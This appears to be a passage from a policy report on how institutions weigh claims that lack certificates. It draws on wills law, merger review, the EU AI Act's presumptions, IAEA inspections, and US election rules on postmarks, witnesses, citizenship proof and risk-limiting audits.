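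South Australia's parliament went further that year and let courts validate a defective will on proof that the deceased had intended the document to be a will, according to Private Law Theory's *Dispensing (With) Electronic Wills* (2024). In the first reported case, *Re Graham*, a woman had not signed in front of her witnesses, but the court accepted her will because other evidence established her intention. Justice Jacobs added that the further a document departed from the formal requirements, the harder it would be to satisfy the court.

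Langbein (1987), in *Excusing Harmless Errors in the Execution of Wills*, reviewed how the South Australian courts had used their power to excuse such errors. The statute required a document, and judges were reluctant to excuse a missing signature. They excused faulty witnessing much more readily, and Langbein concluded that witnesses made "a more modest contribution". He now favoured a harmless-error rule, under which a court asks whether the evidence proves intent rather than how nearly the will complied. In Queensland, where the law required substantial compliance, courts had kept rejecting wills over small defects.

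The South Australian cases suggest that some parts of a certificate matter more than others, and that an institution can learn which ones matter by examining claims that lack them. They provide less evidence about error rates, because court decisions cannot show how many abandoned drafts judges mistook for wills when the only person who knew was dead. Temple Law School's *Irresolute Testators, Clear and Convincing Wills Law* warns of this danger because the proof comes from outside the witnessed document and after the testator's death. Wendel (2017), in *Wills Act Compliance and the Harmless Error Approach*, criticises Langbein's portrayal of strict compliance. If courts were already more forgiving than Langbein suggested, the reform saved fewer wills than his account implies.

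American reformers responded to the risk of error by demanding stronger proof. *Curing Execution Errors and Mistaken Terms in Wills* describes a provision of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for US states, that treats a defective will as valid if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of intent. Relatives who would inherit without the will also have a strong reason to expose a doubtful one. Many regulatory claims have no such opponent, and a company that files reports every year can learn how much the regulator will forgive.

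Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues for a partial version of harmless error that keeps some statutory requirements mandatory. This would spare courts the hardest disputes over whether someone meant a document to be a will, while still letting them excuse other defects.

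## Rules that give uncertified claims partial or conditional weight

Horton's proposal for wills is one of several possible compromises between ignoring uncertified claims and weighing them all. An institution can also give every uncertified claim a fixed weight, accept other proof in place of a certificate, allow extra time to get one, or require certificates only for claims that help the claimant. American food regulators compromise by letting sellers print some weakly supported health claims with a disclaimer. Like a certified-only rule, such rules can limit officials' discretion in advance, but they exclude fewer true claims.

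### A default weight and a few checks

In *Costly verification in collective decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) work out the best rule for a decision-maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo. Each of several agents privately knows a number, their contribution to the policy's value, and the decision-maker wants to adopt the policy if the numbers add up to more than zero. The decision-maker cannot pay agents to tell the truth, but can pay for a check that reveals an agent's number.

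Under the best rule, an agent can vote for or against the policy, and that vote gets a default weight. An agent with a strong case can report its number instead, and the decision-maker then moves that number towards zero by the cost of checking it. The policy passes if the weights add up to more than zero. The decision-maker checks a report only if it is decisive, which means the agent got the outcome it wanted and would not have got it with a vote alone. If the check shows that the agent lied, the decision-maker reverses the decision.

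Suppose a check costs 1 and the default weights are +1 and −1.

| Agent | What the agent does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reports +4 | +3 |
| B | Votes yes without a report | +1 |
| C | Reports −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | | +0.5 |

The policy passes. A's report is decisive, because a bare yes vote from A would have brought the total down to −1.5. The decision-maker therefore checks A, but not B, who made no specific claim, or C, who lost. If B's vote had no weight, the total would be −0.5 and the policy would fail. The decision-maker would then have to check C, because a bare no vote from C would have let the policy pass.

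The deduction for checking costs accounts for having to pay to check A if the policy passes, or C if it is rejected, though it may look like a penalty on honest agents. If B's true number is *b*, passing is worth 4 + *b* − 4.5 − 1 = *b* − 1.5, and rejecting is worth −1. Passing is therefore better whenever *b* is above 0.5, which is also when 3 + *b* − 3.5 is positive.

A gains nothing by exaggerating, whatever A believes about the other agents. An exaggeration helps A only if it changes the outcome, but then A's report is decisive and the check exposes the exaggeration.

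The default weight is meant to reduce the number of checks. Supporters with weak cases are the most tempted to exaggerate, because honesty gives them the smallest chance of getting their way. A higher default weight improves that chance, so the decision-maker can deter them with fewer checks on everyone else, but it also makes decisions about the weakest cases less accurate. Erlanson and Kleiner show that when the lowest weight applies only to a tiny group of agents, the benefit of fewer checks from raising it always outweighs the loss of accuracy.

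They also give a formula for the best default weight when there are two agents. At the best default, the average of supporters' numbers equals the average of whichever is larger for each supporter, the default weight or their number minus the checking cost. If supporters' numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a check costs *c*, the best default is √(2*c*) − *c*, and only supporters with numbers above √(2*c*) report them.

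| Cost of a check | Default weight of a yes vote | Share of supporters who report a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |

In this example, giving a bare vote no weight is best only if checks are free. The best default weight rises quickly at first as checks become more costly, and is already 0.18 when a check costs 0.02. At a cost of 0.5, nobody reports, and every yes vote counts at the supporters' average.

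These results depend on demanding assumptions. The agents' numbers must be independent of each other, an agent's support must always be better news for the decision-maker than its opposition, and checks must never fail. The decision-maker must also keep its promise to check. That may be hard, because nobody lies under the rule, so every check confirms what the agent reported and could easily seem a waste of money.

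Erlanson and Kleiner also consider checks that reveal the truth only with probability *p*. The deduction then grows from *c* to *c*/*p*, and the decision-maker sometimes has to check reports that did not change the outcome. It may also have to cap the weight of very strong reports, because no supporter can be more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely to succeed as the weakest supporter. If checks catch three lies in four, that limit is four.

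The model also assumes a fixed number of agents. A default weight is fairly safe on a company board, where each member has one vote, but much less safe where a claimant can file as many claims as it likes. In the example, four empty claims would outweigh A's checked report.

### Efficiency claims in merger review

Erlanson and Kleiner apply their model to the European Commission's review of large mergers. Firms that want to merge often claim that lower costs or better products will make up for the loss of a competitor. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers* (2004), these efficiencies count only if they benefit consumers, depend on the merger and are verifiable. The firms must supply the proof because they hold most of the information. This is close to a certified-only rule with the Commission as the certifier, although the firms can rely on internal documents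 and past examples as well as outside studies.

According to the European Union's *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (2025), the Commission has never approved a merger solely because efficiencies outweighed the harm to consumers. In a few cases, including General Electric's purchase of Alstom's energy business, it accepted some of the claimed efficiencies and weighed them against the harm.

Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the Commission might do better to assume a set gain from a merger even when the firms document nothing. They also suggest that it might discount claims that are expensive to verify, and that it should work out which claims are decisive before verifying any. The Commission already leans towards this last practice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, the Commission accepted that some of the efficiencies claimed for T-Mobile's merger with Tele2 in the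 Netherlands met all three conditions, but called the analysis "not necessary" because it had found no significant harm to competition.

A default gain is harder to defend. In the *CK Telecoms* case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that some mergers produce efficiencies of their own but that this does not mean all of them do. American economists have been more willing to assume a gain. Farrell and Shapiro give a screening formula for a merger between the makers of two competing products. The pressure to raise the first product's price is

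*D*(*P*₂ − *C*₂) − *EC*₁.

Here *D* is the share of the first product's extra sales, after a price cut, that come from the second product. *P*₂ and *C*₂ are the second product's price and marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), *C*₁ is the first product's marginal cost, and *E* is the assumed percentage reduction in *C*₁ from the merger. Suppose *D* is 0.2, the second product sells for €10, and each product costs €6 to make. The pressure is €0.80 before any credit for efficiencies. An assumed saving of 10% reduces it to €0.20, which is still a sign of a problem. A saving of 15% makes it negative, so the merger passes the screen even though the firms have provided no additional proof.

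The size of the default therefore matters a great deal, and it is seriously disputed. Rose and Sallet, in *The Dichotomous Treatment of Efficiencies in Horizontal Mergers*, argue that American agencies already give mergers an implicit "standard efficiency credit" when they choose which ones to investigate. They think the credit is probably too generous, because much economic research casts doubt on how common and how large the savings are. Barbini and Renié (2026), writing for the consumer organisation BEUC in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups. If that is true of the mergers under review, the right default could be zero or even negative.

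Kaplow (2021), in *Efficiencies in Merger Analysis*, questions whether the credit should be so high that no firm's proven efficiencies seem to exceed it. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, nobody would then bother to report. He also asks why the government may not show that a merger's real savings fall below the credit. More broadly, he objects that evidence of harm and evidence of efficiency are often intertwined. When two drug companies merge, for example, the savings and the loss of competition may both come from the same overlapping research. This makes it difficult to treat the two as separate reports and decide in advance which one needs checking.

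A default weight is only as accurate as the estimate it is based on. Merger authorities still disagree, even with decades of cases to draw on. A regulator of AI models would have far fewer cases, and the models change from year to year.

### Presumptions that evidence can overturn

A rebuttable presumption keeps a certificate useful without making it compulsory. Since 1985 the European Union has built much of its product law this way. Legislation sets broad safety requirements, and at the Commission's request, European standards bodies write detailed technical standards, called harmonised standards. If a product meets a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show another way that its product is safe.

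Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies this presumption to high-risk AI systems that meet the relevant standards, even without an outside certificate. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) assesses its own compliance. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the standards can either assess itself or use an outside assessor, called a notified body. Otherwise, it must use the notified body. The Act thus reserves some outside checks for unusual cases, where the regulator can rely less on a familiar standard.

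Letting claimants use other proof also limits what certifiers can charge. In the earlier illustration with scarce certifiers, a certified-only rule pushed the fee up to 0.4 and left 16% of all value uncounted. Suppose claimants could instead prove their item's quality directly to the institution at a cost of 0.3. Certifiers could then charge no more than 0.3, 70% of items would count instead of 60%, and the uncounted value would fall to 9%. However, the institution would have to examine the extra proofs itself.

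A presumption is of little use until there is a standard to meet, because every claimant has to argue from broad requirements that two officials may read differently. Once a standard exists, claimants may have little practical freedom to depart from it. A small firm that can't afford to design its own proof, or to wait while an official considers it, will follow the standard even if its product is safe without it.

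The other difficulty is that someone has to rebut the presumption. In the earlier example, a model with the imperfect certificate was about 83% likely to be safe. To bring that below the 60% needed for approval, a challenger would need evidence more than three times as common for unsafe models as for safe ones. A researcher with no access to the model may be unable to produce it, and the presumption would then survive because nobody could test it.

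European competition lawyers have had a similar argument. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* reports that a 2024 draft of the Commission's guidance on dominant firms relied heavily on presumptions, and that critics objected to the reversed burden of proof. The final version of September 2026 has fewer presumptions. It still presumes that exclusive dealing distorts competition, but a firm can submit evidence to the contrary. In general, the more likely a practice is to do harm, the less case-specific evidence the Commission needs. The same principle would suit certificates. A certifier with a long record of accuracy could earn a stronger presumption than a new one.

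### Time to supply a missing certificate

A cure period gives a claimant a deadline for fixing a defect in a claim. Indiana's voter identification law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 2008, lets a voter who arrives without photo identification cast a provisional ballot. The ballot counts if the voter goes to a county office within ten days and shows identification or swears to an exemption.

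In his dissent, Justice David Souter described a 2007 local election in Marion County in which 34 voters cast provisional ballots because they lacked identification. Only two reached the county office in time, though most of the other 32 had voted in the county before. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a cure period may save few claims if the claimant has to make a special trip for a single vote. A company with a licence at stake has a much stronger reason to return with the required document.

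Cure periods can also make the final exclusion more accurate. As in Dye's model, silence counts less against a claimant when many claimants have no evidence to show. A cure period gives some of them time to get it, so an institution loses less information by ignoring claims still uncertified after the deadline than by ignoring uncertified claims on the first day.

How a regime treats the claim during the cure period depends on whether mistakes can be undone. An election office can set provisional ballots aside for ten days because the winner does not take office on election night. A regulator can let a product stay on sale while its maker corrects a faulty certificate, if the product can be withdrawn and is unlikely to hurt anyone first. The threshold from the beginning of the report still applies, but *A* and *E* now measure only the harm done by counting or excluding the claim during the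 cure period. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), nobody can recall the copies. The harm from a wrong decision then continues after the deadline, so the claim that the model is safe should not count until it is certified.

Provisional weight also attracts claimants who never intend to get a certificate. If a false claim earns a seller €50,000 a month for three months, the seller can drop the claim at the deadline and keep €150,000. The institution needs a penalty larger than that gain, or a rule that makes the seller repay it.

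Extra time does not help if the certifier cannot act. A 90-day period amounts to a refusal when every qualified evaluator is busy for a year. A deadline that starts when a certifier becomes available would deal with this, but claimants would then have to prove that they had looked for one. It would not have helped the Croydon voters. They could not have returned to fix their ballot papers, because nobody at the count knew who had cast which paper, and only the polling staff could have vouched for the papers.

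### Certificates for favourable claims only

A claimant's statement deserves doubt mainly because the claimant gains if others believe it. An institution could therefore require certificates only for claims in the claimant's favour. A developer's assurance that its model cannot help with a cyberattack would need a certificate, but its admission that the model did help would count without one. American rules of evidence use the same idea. Judges normally exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it.

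Internal documents get similar weight in merger cases. According to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*, in September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's ban on Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli, even though it found material errors in the Commission's market-share figures. Internal documents weighed heavily in the case, and those written in the ordinary course of business counted for more than an economic analysis prepared during the merger review. A manager who writes to colleagues before a regulator takes an interest has less reason to mislead than an economist the firm hires for the case.

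The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 apply the same standard of proof to harms and benefits, which must both be more likely than not. In September, Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* still expected the final version by the end of the year. Wolters Kluwer objects that benefits remain harder to prove, because each of the three conditions has to be met separately, whereas the Commission can prove harm from the evidence as a whole. The reason for this difference, which seems unfair to the merging firms, is that they know far more about the benefits than anyone else and can choose which evidence to present.

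The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, learned in Iraq that inspectors who concentrate on a state's own claims can miss what it has not declared. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and generally found it accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the same site the inspectors visited. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and defectors and foreign governments supplied information.

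The inspectors had largely been right about what Iraq showed them, but their checks could not establish that Iraq had shown them everything. In the following years the IAEA set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, and began to combine its inspections with environmental samples, satellite images, published research and information from other governments. The agency can use this outside evidence without the inspected state's approval. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, also gave the agency broader access in states that accept the protocol.

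Iraq is an imperfect test of the rule, because the IAEA also had limited access before 1991 and better use of tips might not have been enough. Still, the case shows that certifying a favourable claim cannot reveal what was left out. An evaluator may correctly certify the model a developer submits and know nothing about another model the developer withholds. Evidence of such an omission, including chip time the developer cannot account for, has to count without a certificate, because the developer is unlikely to apply for one.

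### When accusations are false

One objection is that accusations can be unreliable too. A rival may want to delay a competitor's product, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency was right to examine the accusation before believing it, and that March it told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

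The rule should consider who gains from a statement as well as whom it hurts. A rival that accuses a developer stands to benefit from the claim. A whistleblower who risks a career to report an employer usually has no such interest, although a large reward or an old grudge can create one. The rule should therefore exempt statements that go against the speaker's interest and treat accusations from interested parties as reasons to investigate.

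Erlanson and Kleiner's rule treats claims against a policy much like claims for it, and it always requires a check on an opposing report that decides the outcome. If A in their model had reported +2 instead of +4, the total would have been −1.5 and C's report would have defeated the policy. The policy would have passed if C had only cast a bare no vote, so the decision-maker would have had to check C.

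The certified model that was about 83% likely to be safe illustrates how much weight each kind of statement should have. Suppose rivals accuse unsafe developers twice as often as safe ones. An accusation reduces the probability to about 70%, which is still enough for approval at the 60% threshold. If unsafe developers are twenty times as likely as safe ones to admit a serious flaw, an admission reduces the probability from 83% to about 19%. A regulator could reasonably suspend approval after the admission but only open an inquiry after the accusation.

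Inquiries take time and money, and a rival could use repeated complaints to wear a developer down. Penalties for knowingly false accusations would discourage this, but penalties for honest mistakes would also silence people who have seen only part of the evidence, as most whistleblowers have.

Claimants can avoid damaging admissions by not looking for bad news. If a developer's own bad test results count against it immediately but its good ones count only once certified, it may run fewer tests. Its staff may also stop writing candid memos, as any company's might after reading the *Booking* judgment. In Hancart's work, a decision-maker gains by promising leniency to an agent who reveals something unfavourable. A regulator could similarly give a developer time to fix a flaw that it reports promptly, and treat the same flaw more severely if someone else discovers it. This leniency rewards only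 developers that have looked for flaws, so the regulator would also need to specify which tests they must run.

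## Elections: valid votes lost and fraud caught

American election law contains many certified-only rules, and lawsuits over them have produced unusually good evidence of what the rules exclude, because officials usually record why they reject a ballot and lawyers can obtain the records. Evidence about the fraud these rules prevent is much weaker, because nobody can count the frauds people decided not to attempt. The certifiers include postal workers, neighbours, poll managers and records offices, and some did their job much better than others.

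### Postmarks in New York

Many states count a mail ballot that arrives after election day if a postmark shows that the voter mailed it in time. This rule stops people from voting after they have seen early results. The Postal Service certifies only the date, so the postmark doesn't show who filled in the ballot.

This rule caused problems in New York's primary of 23 June 2020. Under state law, absentee ballots counted if they arrived before the polls closed. Later ones counted only if they were postmarked by 23 June and arrived within a week. During the COVID-19 pandemic, voters in New York City cast about 415,000 absentee ballots, and the governor had ordered officials to supply postage-paid envelopes. The Postal Service does not normally postmark prepaid mail. It had promised to postmark ballots, and its staff stamped thousands by hand on election night, but thousands more went through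 without a postmark.

Candidates and voters sued, and the federal judge described the ballots the rule had excluded in *Gallagher v. New York State Board of Elections* (Torres, 2020). In Emily Gallagher's race for the State Assembly, 923 of 9,689 absentee ballots had no postmark. In the Brooklyn part of Suraj Patel's race for Congress, which overlapped with Gallagher's district, nearly 14% (1,135 of 8,285) had none. An election official recalled "possibly" 2,000 such rejections in Brooklyn, compared with 20 to 60 in the other boroughs. Errors concentrated in one area are worse than errors spread evenly over a city, because they can favour whichever candidate is weaker in that area.

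Torres could also use arrival dates to establish when people had voted. A ballot that reached officials on 24 June must have been mailed by 23 June. Postal managers testified that ordinary mail within the city could not arrive the next day, so Torres was almost as confident about ballots that arrived on 25 June. Most voters had also dated their signatures on an inner envelope. She ordered officials to count otherwise valid ballots that had arrived on 24 June regardless of postmark, and those that had arrived on 25 June unless they had a late postmark.

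The inference for 25 June is a little weaker than Torres suggested. She relied partly on evidence that over 98% of the city's mail arrives within two days. That figure does not rule out next-day delivery of a ballot posted on 24 June, and elsewhere in the opinion she gives the delivery standard as one to two days. The inference therefore depends mainly on the managers' testimony that next-day delivery was impossible.

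In Gallagher's race, 759 of the 923 unmarked ballots had arrived on those two days, so the order could restore about 82% of them. Torres left out ballots that arrived later because she was less sure when voters had posted them, but she offered to reconsider if they might decide a race. The postmark rule had also partly served its purpose, since officials in Gallagher's race had rejected 361 ballots for late postmarks, though posting a ballot late is usually a mistake rather than fraud. The rule had excluded about five unmarked ballots for every two with late postmarks.

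Before Torres ruled, New York's legislature had changed the law so that ballots arriving the day after election day would not need a postmark in future elections. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Modifying the Postmark Requirement for Mailed Ballots in New York* (2023), Torres declined to extend her order to the November 2020 election, and the parties settled in 2021.

### Nevada's presumption and the Supreme Court's ruling

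Under Nevada law, if a mail ballot arrives by 5 p.m. on the third day after an election and "the date of the postmark cannot be determined", officials treat it as mailed on time. In 2024 the Republican National Committee (RNC) argued that this covered smudged postmarks but not missing ones. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Republican National Committee v. Aguilar* (2024), because in both cases nobody can tell when the post office received the ballot. *Nevada Supreme Court rules non-postmarked ballots can be counted* (Neugeboren, 2024) reports that two of the seven justices preferred the RNC's reading but agreed to leave the election rules unchanged.

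The RNC had identified only 24 such ballots statewide in that year's primary, and it offered no evidence that counting them invited fraud. It argued that voters could protect themselves by asking for a postmark at a post office counter. The Nevada Supreme Court replied that some voters are housebound or live far from a post office, and that the statute does not require voters to do this.

Nevada's presumption could let in a ballot mailed the day after an election if the post office fails to postmark it and delivers it quickly. But a voter cannot plan on this, because it depends on a postal worker's mistake. The earlier worry that a lenient rule will attract false claims is therefore weak here, though it would be much stronger if voters could control whether their envelopes were postmarked.

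On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a broader challenge to late-arriving ballots. The RNC argued that federal law sets a single election day, so ballots must arrive by then. In *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, Barrett (2026), writing for a 5–4 majority, upheld a Mississippi law that counts absentee ballots postmarked by election day and received up to five days later. She reasoned that federal law requires voters to choose by election day but sets no deadline for officials to receive their ballots. Alito (2026) replied in dissent that the electorate chooses through the full set of ballots, which officials do not have until the last one arrives.

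The ruling saved a large number of votes. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court upholds grace periods for mail-in ballots* (2026) counts 18 states and territories with such grace periods. It also cites an official estimate that more than 250,000 ballots with timely postmarks arrived after election day in Washington State in 2024. Under the RNC's rule, election offices could have relied on their own record of when each ballot arrived. That record is more reliable than a postmark, but the arrival date depends on how fast the mail was as well as when the voter voted.

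### When the postmark itself is late

States with grace periods still depend on postmarks, which have become a worse guide to when people mail their ballots. The Postal Service says postmarks "have never provided a perfectly reliable indicator" of when it first received an item (Votebeat, 2026). Under a change that began in 2025, mail dropped off more than 50 miles from a regional hub waits until the next day for collection. In April 2026, the federal Election Assistance Commission (2026) told election officials that same-day postmarks had become less likely.

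The effects appeared in that year's primaries. ProPublica's *Ballot Rejections Soared in Rural Counties After USPS Reduced Mail Service* (2026) compared counties with and without the service cuts in five states. The share of ballots rejected as late was two or three times as high as in 2022 where the Postal Service had cut collections. Any increases elsewhere were far smaller. In 11 mostly rural counties of eastern Washington, nearly 2,000 ballots arrived late, up from about 600. The comparison makes it likely that the cuts caused most of the increase.

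Boston 25 News' *Ballots discounted for late postmarks surged in Washington and Oregon* reports that Oregon officials rejected 7,314 ballots that arrived during the grace period for the May primary because their postmarks were late. The rejection rate was 13%, up from 9.5% two years earlier. At the old rate, officials would have rejected about 2,000 fewer ballots. This is only a rough measure of the harm, since the two primaries attracted different voters and some of the extra ballots may have been posted late.

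A wrong postmark can now be worse for a voter than a missing one. If a ballot was mailed on time, Nevada's rule counts it without a postmark as long as it arrives within three days, but rejects it if the postmark is a day late. Torres's order had the same effect for ballots that arrived on 25 June. She had heard evidence that a postmark probably showed the day of posting, but that is less likely where mail now waits overnight. A rule that lets other evidence replace a missing certificate should probably also let it correct a wrong one.

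Voters can avoid the problem by asking for a free postmark at the counter or by using a drop box, which delivers the ballot directly to the election office. Washington has spent about $300,000 on 21 new drop boxes, or roughly $14,000 each. Even a perfect postmark does not save a ballot that arrives after the grace period. FOX 5 DC's *Mail ballot delays put Postal Service under scrutiny before midterm elections* (2026) reports that California rejected more than 148,000 ballots after its June primary, about 63% of them because they arrived after a seven-day grace period.

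### Witnesses in Wisconsin and North Carolina

Some states also require another adult to sign the envelope of an absentee ballot as a witness. The voter chooses the witness, who may be a friend or relative, so the witness is less independent than a postal worker. But a witness can certify that the voter marked the ballot personally, which is more useful than certifying a date.

Wisconsin rejected about 14,000 absentee ballots for "insufficient certification" in April 2020, roughly 1% of those returned. That category covers missing voter signatures as well as missing witness signatures and addresses, so the figure overstates how many ballots the witness requirement alone excluded. The state's Legislative Audit Bureau later examined 14,710 envelopes from the November 2020 election. It found that 1,022 of them, about 7%, had incomplete witness addresses, but only eight lacked a witness's signature.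 Clerks had already corrected some envelopes, so these figures don't show how often witnesses made mistakes, but they suggest that a strict rule on addresses would have excluded many ballots whose witnesses had signed.

False witness signatures helped to expose a fraud in North Carolina's 9th congressional district in 2018, where the Republican Mark Harris led the Democrat Dan McCready by 905 votes. State law required two witnesses or a notary for each absentee ballot. Leslie McCrae Dowless, an operative for Harris's campaign, paid people to collect absentee ballots from voters, which was illegal. Some of them signed as witnesses to ballots they had not seen voters mark. The envelopes met the formal requirement, so the witness rule did not keep the ballots out of the count.

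When reporters examined copies of the envelopes, they found the same few witnesses' names again and again, so they could find the witnesses and ask who had paid them. Lisa Britt, one of the workers, testified that she had forged her mother's signature to keep her own name from appearing too often, so the organisers knew that repeated witnesses could give them away.

Officials had other clues besides the witness signatures. Harris had won 61% of the mail ballots in Bladen County, although registered Republicans had returned only 19% of them, and officials had received complaints about Dowless after the 2016 election. Those clues might have been enough to start an inquiry, but the signatures gave investigators people to question. In February 2019 the state election board ordered a new election.

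The witness signatures were more useful as a record than as a condition for counting a ballot. To keep that record, a state has to respond in some way to a missing signature, because Dowless's workers could have left the witness line blank if doing so had no consequences. But the state could call the voter instead of rejecting the ballot.

### Proof of citizenship in Kansas

Before 2013, people registering to vote in Kansas swore that they were citizens, with penalties for lying. From 2013, the state required new voters to prove their citizenship with a document such as a birth certificate or passport. The office that had issued the document served as the certifier.

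In *Fish v. Schwab* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Kansas's requirement that people show proof of citizenship when registering to vote. The trial court had found that the requirement blocked 31,089 applicants by early 2016, or nearly 10,000 a year. They made up about 12% of first-time applicants. The court also found that 39 noncitizens had registered between 1999 and 2012, about three a year.

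The comparison is slightly unfair to Kansas, because the 39 noncitizens are only those whom officials found. A better measure is the share of blocked applicants who were noncitizens, and the trial court concluded that nearly all the blocked applicants were citizens. Even if 1% were not, the requirement would have stopped about 310 noncitizens while blocking about 30,800 citizens. By the threshold from the beginning of the report, this would be worthwhile only if registering one noncitizen did about 99 times as much harm as blocking one citizen. Fewer votes were lost than applications blocked, because some of the blocked citizens would not have voted and others could have registered once they found their documents.

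Kansas offered a hearing to citizens who had no documents, but only five people had used it by the time of the trial. As with Indiana's cure period, few people made the effort for the sake of one vote. Officials could also look for noncitizens by comparing the voter rolls with driver's licence records. These records can still list someone as a noncitizen after they have become a citizen, so a match is a good reason to ask the voter for proof but is not enough to cancel a registration.

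### Pennsylvania's handwritten date

Pennsylvania requires voters to write a date beside their signature on the mail ballot envelope. Counties rejected more than 10,000 ballots in the 2022 general election because the date was missing or wrong. This strict formality isn't a certified-only rule, because the voter supplies the date and nobody else confirms it.

The date also does not determine whether a ballot is on time, because Pennsylvania ballots must arrive by 8 p.m. on election day and officials record their arrival. In August 2025, a panel of the federal Third Circuit appeals court ruled in *Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections* that rejecting ballots over the date violates the US Constitution. The full court later declined to rehear the case.

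Defenders of the date could cite one fraud, in which a woman sent in her dead mother's ballot with a date after the mother's death, but officials could also have caught this by checking death records. A more careful cheat would simply have written an earlier date. The date might make voters take the declaration more seriously, an effect Fuller attributed to legal formalities, but the signature beside it already does this. Pennsylvania therefore excluded thousands of votes without gaining the main benefit of a certificate, which is that someone other than the claimant vouches for the claim.

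### Unsigned tapes in Fulton County

One missing certificate can affect many votes. Georgia requires poll workers to print a tape of the totals from each ballot scanner when voting ends, and the poll manager and two witnesses must sign it. In December 2025, a lawyer for Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, acknowledged to the State Election Board that workers had failed to sign more than 130 tapes covering about 315,000 early votes in 2020, an average of about 2,400 votes per tape.

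The activist who brought the complaint argued that signed tapes were the only legal proof of these totals, and that the county therefore had no authority to certify the votes. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes and led in Fulton County by more than 240,000. Excluding the county's early votes would almost certainly have given the state to Donald Trump.

Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, replied that a clerical error did not erase valid votes. Officials had also counted Georgia's presidential ballots three times, once entirely by hand, and Biden won each count. The hand count is a strong answer to the complaint because counting paper ballots checks the scanner's total directly. That is better evidence than three signatures on a tape, which certify only what the scanner reported.

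A recount cannot show whether eligible people cast the ballots or whether anyone added ballots beforehand. To check, officials have to compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who checked in, and examine who had custody of the boxes. Recounts can also contain errors. In 2024 the board reprimanded Fulton County after investigators found that workers had probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice during its recount. That was too few to change the winner, but it shows why a recount needs checks of its own.

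A certified-only rule for tapes would also let a poll manager cancel thousands of votes for an opponent by leaving a tape unsigned. The clerks in *Morgan v Simpson* had a similar power, but each missing stamp invalidated only one vote. It is safer to penalise officials who fail to sign and to settle the count from the paper ballots. Georgia's board took the first of these steps by referring the case to the state's attorney general.

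### Treating a missing ballot as the worst case

Officials can often check a result without recounting every ballot by using a risk-limiting audit. *MERGE* (2024), which proposes a system for voting at remote locations, describes the method. Auditors examine a random sample of paper ballots and keep sampling until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand and correct the result if it was wrong. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

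The audit begins with a list of the ballot containers and the number of ballots in each. Auditors draw random numbers and use the list to find the corresponding ballots. In one common version, they compare each paper ballot with the voting machine's record of it. Each match lowers the P-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing such favourable evidence if the announced winner had lost. A discrepancy that favoured the winner raises it. The audit stops when the P-value falls below the risk limit.

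In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) tell auditors to treat a ballot they cannot find as the worst possible ballot for the announced winner. For example, the random number 17,256 might point to the 142nd ballot in a container that holds only 140. The auditors would then assume that the machine recorded a vote for the winner and the paper shows a vote for a loser, so correcting the mistake would reduce the winner's lead by two. If auditors simply skipped missing ballots, a dishonest official could hide a wrong result by removing the ballots that would reveal it.

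This protects the result because the real ballot could not have been worse for the winner than the imaginary one. The P-value is therefore at least as high as it would have been if auditors had found the ballot, so a wrong result is at least as likely to lead to a full count.

Bañuelos and Stark found, to their surprise, that auditors need to do this only for the missing ballots they draw. Suppose the list gives one container two ballots too many and another two too few. Auditors can never draw the two unlisted ballots, but they may draw the two listed ballots that do not exist. Bañuelos and Stark match each nonexistent ballot with an unlisted one. Every real ballot then has the right chance of selection, and the audit assumes the unlisted ballots are at least as damaging to the reported result as they really are. If the list's total may be too low, auditors need only an upper limit on the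 number of ballots cast. With 22,371 ballots listed and at most 24,000 cast, they draw numbers up to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a missing ballot.

This requires extra work. The figures below come from a common formula for comparison audits. They are for a 5% risk limit, a winner who leads by 2% of all ballots, and an audit in which every ballot that auditors find matches its machine record.

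| Missing ballots drawn | Ballots auditors must draw in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 310 |
| 1 | 650 |
| 2 | 990 |

A single missing ballot in the sample more than doubles the work. If one ballot in a thousand is missing, a sample of 310 has about a 27% chance of including at least one. If more than roughly 0.3% are missing, they raise the P-value faster on average than matching ballots lower it, so an audit that does not finish early will probably become a full hand count. But at least 1% of ballots would have to be missing to overturn a 2% lead, since each can reduce the lead by only two votes. The method can therefore force a full count even when missing ballots could not have changed the winner. When the list is accurate and officials know the exact number of ballots, the method adds no work.

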